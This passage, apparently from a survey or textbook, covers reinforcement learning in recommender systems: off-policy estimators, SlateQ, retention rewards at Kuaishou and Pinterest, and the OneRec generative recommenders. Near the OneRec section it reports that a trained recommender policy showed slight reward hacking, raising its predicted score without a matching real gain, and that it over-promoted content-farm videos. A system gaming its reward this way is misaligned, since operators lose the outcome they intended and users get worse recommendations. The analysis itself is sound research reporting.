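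For sessions, importance sampling and the doubly robust method both multiply the weights from the first step onwards, so the products can become extremely large, just as they do in training. The direct method avoids this but depends on a model that may be wrong about items the old policy seldom showed. Yu and colleagues found that some user models predicted held-out ratings well but greatly overestimated the reward for rarely logged items. Policies trained on those models had high predicted rewards but collected low ones. Training a policy to maximize predicted reward tends to steer it towards items whose rewards the model overestimates.

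All three methods can also treat a correlation as an effect. Rawat lists conditions for interpreting an estimate from logged data causally. One is that the recorded history must account for anything that influenced both the recommendation and the response. For example, an old recommender might have used people's locations to show local news mainly to local people. If the new state leaves out location, local news will look popular with everyone, and the estimate for a policy that shows it widely will be too high.

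### A 2026 test on five billion interactions

Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, combine these methods in a music recommender and use Yambda-5B, a public data set of five billion interactions. They replace the recurrent network with a transformer, which can draw on any earlier event directly instead of through a chain of updates. Each track has a single vector, whereas generative recommenders generate an item's identifier piece by piece.

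The state is the user's history so far, in stretches of up to 512 events. It includes tracks the user searched for, but only recommended tracks count as actions. The reward for a track is 1 for a like, plus up to 0.1 depending on the proportion the user listened to, and the discount factor is 0.9. A session is an unbroken run of recommended tracks.

Chen and colleagues corrected only for the current recommendation. Matveev and colleagues multiply the weights for up to ten recommendations, starting with the current one, and cap the product at 0.5. Training starts with the new policy as a copy of the estimated old one, so every weight is initially 1 and every product exceeds the cap. The method then divides by the total weight, which cancels the common factor of 0.5. The correction can therefore reduce the influence of sequences that the new policy has become less than half as likely to produce,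 but it can't give extra influence to rare sequences that the new policy makes more likely. That extra influence rescued item 10 in the ten-item example.

The baselines were two transformers of the same size and training budget. One learned to predict the next recommended track, and the other learned only from tracks that users liked or heard to the end. The old policy's actual return in the test data was 0.586 per session.

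| Policy | Direct method | Importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts the next track | 0.528 | 1.307 | 0.605 |
| Learns from liked or finished tracks | 0.538 | 1.332 | 0.618 |
| REINFORCE with multi-step weights | 0.540 | 1.468 | 0.631 |

REINFORCE ranks first with all three estimators. Its lead over the second-best policy is 0.2% by the direct method, 2% by the doubly robust method and 10% by importance sampling. All three new policies score below the old policy's 0.586 by the direct method, but above it by the other two.

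The importance sampling figures can't be right in absolute terms. A model trained to predict what the old policy would recommend should get roughly the same reward as the old policy, yet its estimate is more than twice as high. Of the two causes Matveev and colleagues suggest, errors in the estimated logging probabilities are more likely. The other, the cap on the evaluation weights, can't explain an overestimate, because rewards are never negative and capping can only lower the total. The errors in the logging probabilities also affect the doubly robust figures.

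The multi-step weights helped a little. The doubly robust estimate was 0.613 without correction, 0.625 with one weight and 0.631 with ten. Fifteen weights gave a slightly lower estimate than ten. Without correction, REINFORCE did worse than simply learning from liked and finished tracks. Matveev and colleagues report no margins of error, so it is hard to tell whether differences this small are reliable.

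Matveev and colleagues also tried planning when recommending a track. The system simulates several possible continuations of the session, each up to eight tracks long, and plays the first track of the best one. With enough simulations, the model trained on liked and finished tracks matched REINFORCE when evaluated by the direct method. But the same user model chose the tracks and scored them, so the result doesn't show that real listeners would benefit, as they acknowledge.

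They say the study's main limitation is the lack of a live test, and they plan to compare their offline estimates with live results on a short-video platform. They know of no earlier work that applied doubly robust evaluation to whole recommendation sessions. As of mid-2026, then, a service could estimate the long-run value of a new policy from its logs, but had little evidence about how accurate the estimate would be.

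### How well offline scores predict live results

Most researchers can't run live tests on a platform, so they rely on simpler offline scores, such as how highly a model ranks the items that users went on to choose. In *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020) compared these scores with simulated online performance for eleven recommenders in six environments. Better offline scores generally went with higher ratings from the simulated users, including in an environment where tastes shifted and users got bored, but beyond a certain point, improving the offline score brought little benefit. The offline data were a uniform random sample of users and items, which removed the bias that real logs inherit from earlier recommenders, so offline scores computed from real logs are probably less reliable.

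Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, ran a live test at the German online retailer OTTO. They built one model that they could shift between predicting clicks and predicting orders, and gave each of five settings to a fifth of users. They measured recall offline, as the share of clicked items that the model had ranked in its top 20. Over two weeks and 26.5 million impressions, a 1% rise in recall went with a 0.9% rise in the click rate and a 0.2% fall in the proportion of clicks that led to an order. All five settings came from the same model, so the test is weaker evidence for comparing different designs, and it covered only immediate outcomes.

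Recommenders can rank very differently on logged data than with live users. Zheng and colleagues tested five existing methods alongside their own news recommender, first on logs and then on live users. Of the five, Wide & Deep, a neural click predictor, had the highest click rate on the logs and the lowest with live users. The reverse was true of HLinUCB, a bandit method. The logs held responses only to articles that an earlier system had chosen, so a method that explores had little chance to benefit.

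To reduce recency bias, Chang and colleagues hid recent items from the network. The more items they hid, the worse the network predicted the next item in the logs. A team that chose its models by offline accuracy would therefore have rejected the change, but with live users it increased enjoyment, variety and the number of people who came back each day.

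## From 2019: estimating rewards that arrive much later

With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away has a weight of about 0.00004, so it has almost no influence on what the service recommends today. Satisfaction and habits can take much longer than that to change. Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments*, estimate that a recommender's influence on a user's hidden state can last 10,000 to 100,000 steps. They cite experiments in which the number and quality of adverts changed people's willingness to click on them over months, and a YouTube test in which more varied recommendations affected engagement similarly slowly.

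A discount factor of 0.9999 would give a reward 10,000 steps away a weight of 0.37. But the sample bound for tabular methods grows with the cube of the horizon, so raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9999 multiplies the bound by about a million. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make each decision cover more steps, or to replace the late reward with an earlier one.

### Chocolate and kale

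Mladenov and colleagues explain the difficulty with a toy model that has two kinds of item. Chocolate is appealing now but lowers the user's satisfaction, while kale is less appealing but raises it. The model keeps a running score $p$ of what the user has seen, and satisfaction $s$ depends on that score:

$$p_{t+1} = 0.9\,p_t \pm 1, \qquad s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.25\,p}}$$

Kale adds 1 and chocolate subtracts 1. Average engagement is $8s$ for chocolate and $2s$ for kale, so chocolate always produces more immediate engagement.

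A neutral user has $p = 0$ and $s = 0.5$, and gives 4 units of engagement for chocolate or 1 for kale. One chocolate item lowers satisfaction only to 0.44, and one kale item raises it only to 0.56. Showing only chocolate eventually lowers satisfaction to 0.08 and engagement to 0.61 per item. Showing only kale gives 1.85 per item, and repeating two kale items and one chocolate gives about 2.86.

The order of the items matters a great deal over time, but a single item matters little, because the service can make up for a poor choice with the next one. The gap in long-run value between the best action and the second best, which Mladenov and colleagues call the advantage, is therefore small at most levels of satisfaction. The service also has to infer satisfaction from noisy behaviour. Let $\varepsilon$ measure how much its summary of the user's history misses about the next hidden state. The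 resulting error in an action's value can be as large as

$$\frac{\varepsilon\, r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, $r_{\max} = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this is 10. If the service overestimates one action by 10 and underestimates the other by 10, it can choose wrongly even when the true gap is nearly 20. More data would not remove this error, because it comes from what the state representation leaves out. When Mladenov and colleagues added noise to the satisfaction level, Q-learning could barely tell chocolate from kale except when satisfaction was very high.

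### Holding a choice for several steps

Their remedy, advantage amplification, makes the service repeat the same action for $k$ steps. A wrong choice then loses about $k$ times as much reward, so it is easier to distinguish from noise.

The method assumes that the hidden state changes slowly. More precisely, the optimal long-run value of an action may change by at most $L$ from one step to the next when the service takes that action. The best policy that holds each action for $k$ steps then loses at most

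$$\frac{2kL}{1-\gamma}$$

compared with the best policy that can switch at every step. In the toy model, blocks of five cost little. Ten kale items followed by five chocolates give about 2.76 per item, only 3% less than the finer pattern.

Mladenov and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the enlarged gap. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $k = 5$ and $L = 0.001$, a gap of 0.5 grows to at least 1.42. The bound subtracts the possible loss from holding, so it gives no useful guarantee for a gap of 0.2. Because the guarantee covers only the easier decisions, which have larger gaps, the evidence for the harder ones comes from simulation.

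They trained ten Q-learning policies for each setting of the toy model, with 30,000 simulated interactions per policy, and added increasing noise to the satisfaction level. At a discount factor of 0.99, holding actions for several steps nearly doubled performance in the best case. They suspect part of the gain comes from better training data, because random choices in blocks of five produce long runs of kale or chocolate, which item-by-item random choices seldom do.

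A less strict version penalizes the system each time it changes its action, so it can still react to a sudden event. This gave smaller gains, and too large a penalty made the policy worse than no penalty. A real service wouldn't show the same video five times, but it could keep a broader choice fixed. In another simulation, the system chose how nutritious its recommendations should be while the individual items varied, and the improvement was similar.

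### SlateQ

Services usually show many items at once, which Mladenov and colleagues ignored. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* addresses this with SlateQ, which calculates the value of a slate from the values of its items. It assumes that the user picks at most one item from the slate, and that the reward and the user's next state depend only on what they pick.

SlateQ also needs a choice model, which gives the probability of each pick. Each item $i$ has an appeal $v(s,i)$ to a user in state $s$, and so does picking nothing. The probability of picking $i$ from slate $A$ is its share of the total appeal:

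$$P(i \mid s, A) = \frac{v(s,i)}{v(s,\text{nothing}) + \sum_{j \in A} v(s,j)}$$

Let $\bar Q(s,i)$ be the long-run value if the user picks $i$. The value of the slate is then the average over the possible picks, including nothing:

$$Q(s,A) = \sum_{i} P(i \mid s,A)\,\bar Q(s,i)$$

Suppose a user shown a slate of two items picks the first with probability 0.5, the second with probability 0.2 and nothing with probability 0.3. The long-run values of these outcomes are 4, 10 and 3. Picking nothing has some value because the user may come back. The slate is worth $0.5 \times 4 + 0.2 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 3 = 4.9$.

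Replacing the first item with one that has the same long-run value but a fifth of the appeal changes the probabilities to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The value of the slate rises to 5.5 because the less appealing item draws fewer users away from the one worth 10. The bookshop at Mitos could not account for this because its model assumed that books on a list did not compete.

The service learns item values from its logs. Suppose a user picks $i$, gives reward $r$, moves to state $s'$ and sees slate $A'$ next. The target for $\bar Q(s,i)$ is

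$$r + \gamma \sum_{j} P(j \mid s', A')\,\bar Q(s', j)$$

This version, known as SARSA, uses the slate the user saw next instead of the best possible one. It therefore estimates the value of the current policy, which avoids off-policy learning, one part of the deadly triad. Choosing slates by the new estimates is one policy improvement step in policy iteration.

To build a slate, the service can rank items by their appeal multiplied by their long-run value. This shortcut can miss the best slate, which a linear program can find in time polynomial in the number of items.

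### The YouTube test

YouTube's existing ranker was myopic, but it already had most of what SlateQ needed. The Google team used its input features, which covered the user's past behaviour and fixed attributes, as the state. They kept the neural network's structure and added an output for long-run value. They estimated each item's appeal from the existing click predictions.

This saved work and made the comparison fair, since the two systems had the same information about each user. It also meant that SlateQ could not respond to a change in satisfaction that those features did not capture, however far ahead it planned.

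The team ran the test for three weeks on a small share of YouTube homepage users. The control group had the production system, which Google had tuned heavily for immediate engagement. The test group's ranking score used long-run value instead of immediate engagement and was otherwise unchanged. Visits can be hours or weeks apart, so the system discounted engagement by elapsed time instead of by step, and counted it only up to a fixed number of days.

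Users in the test group had significantly more engagement time per session throughout the three weeks. The paper charts the gain but doesn't give a number for it in the text. More of the engagement came from items near the top of the page, and the top three positions account for about 95% of engagement.

This is better evidence for planning ahead than the YouTube tests by Chen and colleagues, in which both groups counted later rewards. But the outcome was time spent, and three weeks is short when habits change over months.

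### What simulated users can show

The SlateQ team also tested their method on simulated users in an environment called RecSim. Each user had 200 units of time, and each item used up four. High-quality items prolonged the session by giving some of that time back. Users chose items by topic and learned their quality only afterwards. Most topics had low average quality. Each item also slightly raised or lowered the user's interest in its topic.

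| Policy | Average engagement per user |
|---|---|
| Random | 159.2 |
| Myopic | 166.3 |
| SlateQ, in the version tested on YouTube | 168.4 |
| SlateQ, with full Q-learning and the best slate each time | 174.6 |

In a separate comparison, SlateQ reached 170.7, while a method that learned a value for each whole slate reached 164.2, even though it had only 1,140 slates to learn. SlateQ still outperformed the myopic policy when users read the slate from top to bottom, a behavior its choice model did not account for.

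Google later released RecSim as a general platform, with separate models for users, items and choices. *Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) criticized RecSim's users and items as too simple and based on too little data. *RecSim NG* (Mladenov, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) describes RecSim's successor, which lets designers hide part of the user's state from the recommender and fit the user model to logged data. One demonstration simulates 2,000 users and 80 content providers, who produce more when people consume their work. A policy that promoted neglected providers gave users an average total benefit of 161, compared with 131 for a policy that always showed each user the closest matches.

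The RecSim NG team regard simulation mainly as a way to compare methods under controlled conditions. It works well for this because the designer knows the hidden state and can change one assumption at a time. A simulation can show whether an algorithm finds a long-run benefit that exists, and whether it still works when its assumptions are slightly wrong. But the designer chooses the size of that benefit, so a simulation can't show how large it is for real people.

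In the chocolate and kale model, for example, the number 0.25 in the satisfaction formula sets how strongly past items affect satisfaction. At that value, serving only kale yields three times as much as serving only chocolate. At 0.1, chocolate yields more, with 2.15 per item compared to 1.46 for kale. It would take an experiment on real users to determine which value is closer to the truth.

Some later research relies on simulation alone. For example, *FedSlate* (Deng, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) extended SlateQ to people who move between platforms, but was tested only in RecSim. Newer simulators, such as the one in *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026), use a software agent that reads each page of recommendations as text and decides what to click. This may make the simulated clicks more realistic, but it still does not provide evidence of how people change over months.

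### Learning from the time until the next visit

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, trained a recommender to improve retention directly. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) scores each session by the time until the user opens the app again. Its method, RLUR, learns to minimize the discounted total of these times.

Existing models predict eight responses to each video, such as watching for a long time, liking and commenting. At each request, RLUR picks eight weights for combining these predictions and shows the six videos with the highest combined scores. It therefore chooses eight numbers instead of one video out of millions.

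RLUR applies no discount between requests in the same session and a factor of 0.95 between sessions. If a user makes 50 requests per session, a return ten sessions away is 500 requests in the future but still has a weight of 0.60. If the factor of 0.95 applied to every request instead, the weight would be less than 10⁻¹¹.

Return times are a noisy reward because people also return or stay away for reasons unrelated to the videos. Cai and colleagues therefore divide each return time by its predicted value. They train separate policies for very active and less active users, whose return times differ greatly, and they add watch time and interactions as more frequent rewards.

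In a live test lasting more than 100 days, app openings rose by 0.45%, daily users by 0.2%, next-day retention by 0.053% and seven-day retention by 0.063%. Most of these gains grew slowly for 80 days and then sharply for 20, and the paper does not explain why. The test compared the new system with a standard automated search for good ranking weights, so it does not separate the benefit of planning ahead from the benefits of the new reward and learning method.

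In a simulation, Cai and colleagues tested this separately by comparing two simplified versions of RLUR, one that counted only the next return and one that also counted later ones. Counting later returns shortened the average return time from 2.001 to 1.961 days, or by 2%.

### Surrogate rewards at Pinterest

Most services would rather not wait for retention data. A surrogate reward is an early, measurable signal that stands in for a distant outcome. *Impatient Bandits* gives an example from medicine, where a change in cholesterol can stand in for heart disease.

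In July 2026 Pinterest, where people browse and save images called Pins, published a method for finding such signals. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, started with people who had used the service on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. The researchers looked at what these people did on a given day and whether they then became regular users, with at least three active days in each of the next two weeks, as about 4% did.

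The researchers built roughly a thousand candidate signals from 174 measurements. Raw counts mostly reflect how much a person has seen, so the researchers divided each count by the number of Pins shown and subtracted the person's usual rate. Suppose someone normally clicks on 4 of 50 Pins and today clicks on 10 of 200. The count has gone up, but the rate has fallen from 8% to 5%.

Clicks and brief looks at many topics had seemed to predict regular use, but after this adjustment they predicted the opposite. Saving Pins, following a chain from one Pin to related ones, and engaging deeply with varied topics still predicted regular use. A random forest trained on the signals had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.70, meaning that it scored a person who became a regular user higher than one who didn't 65% to 70% of the time.

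From these results, Wang and colleagues designed three rewards. For the first, the ranking model learns to predict the discounted sum of valuable actions in the rest of the session. The second is a penalty for Pins that people open and abandon almost at once. The third gives extra weight when people engage with Pins outside their established interests. The table shows the results of tests on the main feed. Each test used 1.5% of traffic and usually ran for three to four weeks. A successful session includes at least one action such as saving a Pin, opening a Pin or searching.

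| Reward | Successful sessions | Total time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Later downloads and screenshots in the session | +0.36% | +0.10% |
| Penalty for Pins abandoned almost at once | +0.16% | +0.35% |
| Engagement outside established interests | +0.10% | +0.15% |

The reward for deeper sessions also raised the number of weekly users by 0.1%. This is better evidence of retention than the count of successful sessions, which rises partly by definition when a system learns to encourage saves and downloads.

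Pinterest's method uses supervised learning and does not build estimates on other estimates, so its value estimates cannot diverge as they can in Q-learning. Its rewards cover only user actions within the same session or day. Any longer-term benefit depends on the link between those early actions and later visits.

### Learning a reward from preferences

Choosing a surrogate by hand requires a decision about how much each action is worth. Xue, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *PrefRec*, avoid this by asking a judge to compare two stretches of user history. In one, a user might visit more and more often, while in the other a user drifts away. A neural network then assigns a reward to each step so that the totals, $R_0$ and $R_1$, predict the judge's choice:

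$$P(\text{judge prefers history 1}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_0} + e^{R_1}}$$

If the totals are $R_0 = 1$ and $R_1 = 2$, the predicted probability is 0.73. The trained network assigns a reward to every recommendation, and an ordinary reinforcement learning method can use these rewards.

Xue and colleagues call these human preferences, but in their experiments a script generated them. It compared 20,000 pairs of user histories from a short-video platform by how far users exceeded their own average session length or visit frequency. The researchers scored the trained policies on the same measures, using logged data with no live test. PrefRec beat the best of seven other methods by 21% on session length and 55% on visit frequency.

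The experiment shows that a network can turn judgements about whole histories into useful rewards for single steps, but it doesn't show what people would prefer. Human judges would also struggle to tell from these logs whether a user who visits more often is more satisfied or has a habit they regret.

### Predicting retention and causing it

A signal can predict retention without causing it. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) gives the example of free time, which makes people watch more of a streaming service and also makes them less likely to cancel. A recommender that gets people to watch more does not give them more free time, so it will reduce cancellations by less than the correlation between viewing and retention suggests.

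The effect can have the opposite sign, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. Suppose a change makes 90 loyal subscribers, who were not going to cancel, watch ten minutes more a day. Ten wavering subscribers watch two minutes less, and their chance of cancelling rises from 0.3 to 0.5. Average viewing rises by 8.8 minutes a day, but the service loses two more subscribers.

*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) sets out two conditions under which a surrogate gives the right answer. Surrogacy requires that, among users with the same surrogate value, the long-term outcome does not depend on which recommender they had. Comparability requires the relationship between the surrogate and the outcome to be the same in the new experiment as in the old data. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) notes that surrogacy can't be tested in practice. A permanent change to a recommender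 is also likely to violate surrogacy, since the new system keeps affecting users after the service has measured the surrogate.

Wang and colleagues describe part of their evidence as "observational rather than causal", and one of their tests shows why that matters. In the observational data, pins that people abandoned within a second were a bad sign. When Pinterest first penalised these pins, the overall figures for the main feed improved. It took a long experiment to find that occasional users had become less engaged and returned less often, and that the main feed had taken activity away from other parts of the service. The penalty helped both occasional and more frequent users only after the team lowered the threshold for occasional users to half a second.

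Kuaishou saw a similar problem with live streams. *Supervised Learning-enhanced Multi-Group Actor Critic for Live Stream Allocation in Feed* (2024) reports that inserting a live stream at every request greatly increased live-stream viewing but reduced retention and total time spent in the app.

Surrogates can also stop working once a service optimises them. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. One participant described a platform where engagement on day 7 predicts engagement on day 60. A team could raise day 7 engagement by sending a notification every seven days, but it would then stop being a good predictor of day 60 engagement. The experts preferred surrogates learned from past experiments to those learned from ordinary logs, but few platforms have run enough long experiments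 to learn them that way.

### Comparison with well-tuned myopic systems

Live tests show that longer-horizon objectives can beat good myopic systems. YouTube's SlateQ test is the clearest example. At Pinterest, models with rewards for deeper sessions beat models that predicted only immediate engagement, by 0.15% in successful sessions on the related-Pins page and 0.14% in notifications. Zheng and colleagues' much smaller test of a news recommender had results in the same direction.

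The gains from planning ahead on large platforms are mostly a few tenths of a percent or less, and improvements to other parts of a recommender can have effects of the same size. In *SWIM* (2026), a new way of scoring whole lists of videos raised Kuaishou's seven-day retention measure by 0.048% within a week (95% confidence interval 0.01% to 0.09%). RLUR raised seven-day retention by 0.063%. Gains this small still matter, since 0.05% of Kuaishou's 400 million daily users is 200,000 people, but they make it hard to say that planning ahead is a better investment than other engineering. Companies also choose which tests to publish, so the published gains probably overstate the usual result.

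There is some evidence that short experiments are usually good enough. Sigerson and colleagues cite a Netflix analysis of 200 tests, in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. This is stronger evidence for short tests than for myopic recommenders, because a two-week test measures the combined effect of many recommendations on each user.

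The exceptions tend to involve the quality of content. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or sensational. After three weeks, watch time was down by 0.5%, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group. Facebook removed some of its penalties for low-quality content, including clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active after a month but less active after two years.

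The SlateQ test also lasted three weeks, which would have been too short to detect YouTube's later gain from demoting trashy videos. None of these live tests shows that an algorithm can plan over the 10,000 or more steps that Mladenov and colleagues had in mind. YouTube and Facebook learned about the slow effects of low-quality content by changing a ranking rule and waiting to see the results.

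## From 2020: models that read the whole user history

The methods for late rewards mostly took their description of the user from an existing system. SlateQ, for example, could not respond to a change in satisfaction that YouTube's features missed. From about 2020, engineers at large platforms worked on improving that description. A recurrent network updates a single vector after each event, so any detail it discards at that point is unavailable for later recommendations. The newer models keep the events and compute which ones are relevant only when they make a recommendation.

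### Attention and its cost

These models rely on self-attention, the central operation of the transformer. The network turns each event $i$ into a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, all vectors of length $d$. It then replaces the event with a weighted average of values:

$$o_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_l e^{\,q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d}}}$$

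The exponent measures how relevant event $j$ is to event $i$. Suppose a user has just watched a cooking video, and the exponent is 2 for each of two earlier cooking videos and 0 for a football clip. Normalized over these three earlier events, the weights are about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. A cooking video from three years ago gets the same weight as a recent one unless the network has learned to give older events less weight.

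Reading a whole history takes a lot of computation because the model compares every event with every other. A history of 10,000 events makes 100 million pairs in each layer of the network, and 100,000 events make 10 billion. Kuaishou has to answer more than 400,000 requests a second, each within half a second, according to *OneRec Technical Report* (2025).

Long histories also dilute the weight on relevant events. If 10 of 10,000 events are relevant, and the exponents are again 2 for relevant events and 0 for the rest, the relevant events get less than 1% of the total weight. The network has to learn a much larger gap between the exponents to pick them out.

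### Searching and compressing

Alibaba's Search-based Interest Model (SIM), from 2020, scores a candidate item by first finding past events that resemble it, such as purchases in the same category, and then applying attention only to those. If 200 of 10,000 events match, attention compares the candidate with only those 200. The search depends on the candidate, so the method suits ranking a shortlist better than choosing from a whole catalogue. A search by category would also miss events that matter for another reason, such as a recent pram purchase, which may change the kind of holiday someone wants.

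Compressing the user's history avoids a new search through it for each candidate. *GR-LLMs* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a survey from Alibaba, describes KuaiFormer, a Kuaishou model that summarises early, middle and recent behaviour separately.

Other engineers redesigned the transformer, and the best known result is HSTU, which researchers at Meta published in 2024. It puts a user's actions and features into one chronological sequence and treats ranking as predicting what the user does next. It also drops the division that makes attention weights add up to 1, so the output can reflect the number of past events that match as well as their share. Yang and colleagues credit it with the first evidence that large recommenders improve predictably with size, as language models do.

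### Naming an item with shared tokens

In *A Survey on Generative Recommendation*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) contrast recommenders that score each pair of user and item with ones that generate the item. Here, a generative recommender means a sequence model that produces the identifiers of recommended items directly from the user's history. A language model can write any sentence from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, but a video service that gave every video its own token would need billions.

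TIGER, a 2023 method, gives each item a semantic ID, a short series of tokens that similar items partly share. *MiniOneRec* (Kong, Sheng and colleagues, 2025), which presents an open-source recommender of this kind, explains how to build one. A text encoder turns the item's title and description into a vector. The system finds the closest vector in a first list of codes, subtracts it, finds the closest match for the remainder in a second list, and repeats this with a third.

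Here is a small example with two codes at each level:

| Level | Code 1 | Code 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0) | (0, 4) |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (0.2, 0) | (−0.2, 0) |

A video with the vector (4.2, 1.1) is nearest to code 1 at the first level, which leaves a remainder of (0.2, 1.1). That remainder is nearest to code 2 at the second level, which leaves (0.2, 0.1), and this is nearest to code 1 at the third. The video's ID is therefore 1-2-1. A similar video at (3.9, 1.0) gets the ID 1-2-2, so whatever the model learns about the prefix 1-2 applies to both. A video that nobody has watched yet also gets an ID, so the model can use what it has learned about the tokens in that ID.

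Kong and colleagues use three levels of 256 codes each, so 768 tokens can form about 16.8 million distinct IDs. They say this is enough for hundreds of millions of products, but many products in a catalogue of that size would have to share an ID.

### How OneRec describes a user

OneRec, which Kuaishou introduced in 2025, combines a very long history with semantic IDs. It was meant to replace the usual cascade, in which one set of models finds candidates and others rank them in stages.

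Its description of the user has four parts:

- one vector for fixed facts such as age and gender;
- the 20 most recent interactions, with details such as play time, likes and dislikes;
- 256 interactions with especially strong engagement;
- a summary of up to 100,000 videos from the user's whole time on the app.

To build the summary, the system sorts the user's videos into groups with similar content. The number of groups is the cube root of the number of videos, rounded down, and the system divides each group again by the same rule until the groups are small. For example, 100,000 videos form 46 groups of about 2,200 videos on average, and a group of that size splits into 12. The video nearest the centre of a group supplies features such as the creator, while play times and dates are averages over the group. This gives a sequence of 2,000 entries, which a small attention network reduces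 to 128 vectors.

The encoder, the part of the network that processes the history, therefore receives 405 vectors and compares about 164,000 pairs per layer instead of 10 billion. However, averaging the dates hides the direction of change. Two users with the same videos and the same average date may have similar summaries, even if one watched steadily over five years and the other watched half the videos at the start and half last month. The recent interactions would show some of that difference.

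The network's second part, the decoder, then generates the three tokens of an ID. A video's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 give 0.12. The system uses beam search, which keeps the most probable partial IDs at each level, and ends with up to 512 candidates.

In pre-training, the model learns to predict the IDs of videos that Kuaishou's earlier recommenders showed. The OneRec team added reinforcement learning because a model trained only this way cannot do better than the system it imitates.

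### What the reinforcement learning rewards

For a random 1% of the users in its training data, the system generates 512 videos each and asks a reward model to score them. The reward model is a neural network based on SIM. It predicts clicks, long views, likes and similar responses and combines them into one number, the P-Score. The method, a variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each video with the others generated for the same user:

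$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If four videos have P-Scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, the results are about −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Training raises the probability of videos with positive values and lowers the probability of videos with negative values.

As a side effect of lowering probabilities, more than half of the IDs that the model generated after reinforcement learning matched no video. This could happen because there are far more possible IDs than videos. An extra reward for valid IDs raised the valid share to 95%.

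In one comparison, the policy's reward was the predicted chance that the user would watch the video. Training on the policy's own latest suggestions, rather than on those of the pre-trained model, raised this predicted chance by 5.6%, but the gain in time spent in the app rose only from 1.51% to 1.56%. The OneRec team describe this as slight reward hacking, meaning that the policy raised its score without a matching improvement in what the score was meant to measure.

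OneRec had a different problem with content farms, accounts that post recycled clips. Without filters, it showed far more of their videos than the old system did. The reward didn't account for Kuaishou's wish to limit these videos, so the team had to notice the problem and change the reward. They scaled it down for content-farm videos whenever the share of such videos passed a target, which cut their exposure by 9.6% without hurting watch time.

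### The live results

Kuaishou tested OneRec for a week on 5% of traffic in its main app and in Kuaishou Lite. The table includes the later test of OneRec-V2, which also ran for a week on 5% of traffic.

| System | Compared with | Time in main app | Time in Lite | Likes in main app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OneRec, generator alone | Old cascade | +0.01% | +0.06% | −2.00% |
| OneRec, reward model picks from the generated videos | Old cascade | +0.54% | +1.24% | +2.43% |
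| OneRec-V2 | OneRec | +0.47% | +0.74% | +3.92% |

Kuaishou treats a 0.1% change in time spent as significant, so the generator alone only matched the old system on time spent, and likes fell. Matching the old system was still an achievement, because OneRec cost about a tenth as much to run as the cascade. But the improvement in engagement came from bringing back a ranking step. OneRec later handled about a quarter of requests in the two apps.

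### OneRec-V2

*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) reports that the first version of OneRec was inefficient. In a model with a billion parameters and a history of 512 entries, 97.66% of the computation went to processing the user's history and only 2.34% to generating the recommended video.

V2 removes the encoder. It computes keys and values from the history once, and the three token positions of the new video look them up at each layer. Past events no longer attend to one another, so with 3,000 entries, the length Kuaishou uses in the live system, each layer makes about 9,000 comparisons instead of 9 million. At a billion parameters, V2 needs about 6% of the computation of an encoder and decoder of equal size, and its prediction error is almost the same (3.27 against 3.28).

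So comparing past events with each other added very little to predicting the next video that Kuaishou showed. Whether a user is slowly losing interest might depend more on how older and newer events compare, but the test did not measure loss of interest.

The V2 team also changed the reward. They warn that a policy trained only on a reward model may learn the model's quirks, and that scoring generated videos takes too much computation to do for more than a small share of users. V2 learns from real watch time instead. It compares how long a user played a video with how long the same user played other videos of similar length. A video played for longer than 90 of 100 comparable videos scores about 0.9. Videos with the top quarter of scores in each training batch get a reward of +1, videos that users marked as disliked get −1, and the rest get 0.

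This removes the errors of the reward model, though watch time is still only a proxy for satisfaction. In tests of the new architecture against the first OneRec, the reward model increased comments in the main app by 15.5%, compared with 0.9% for watch-time rewards, but watch-time rewards did slightly better on time spent. The number of videos watched fell by 0.9% when the training data excluded V2's own recommendations and rose by 0.7% when it included them.

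A separate test with 1% of traffic sent every request to V2. Likes, comments and other interactions rose by 10% to 31%, but views of newly uploaded videos fell by 45% in the main app and 37% in Lite. The drop is surprising because semantic IDs should in principle help new videos, and the V2 team do not explain it. A one-week test is too short to show how a service is affected when its creators struggle to get their first viewers.

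Kuaishou was still developing V2 in early 2026. *Quantized Inference for OneRec-V2* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a production-scale version that has about 4 billion parameters and uses 0.5 billion of them for each token. Lower numerical precision and faster software cut its response time from 139 to 70 milliseconds, with no consistent change in engagement.

### Copying a ranking model instead

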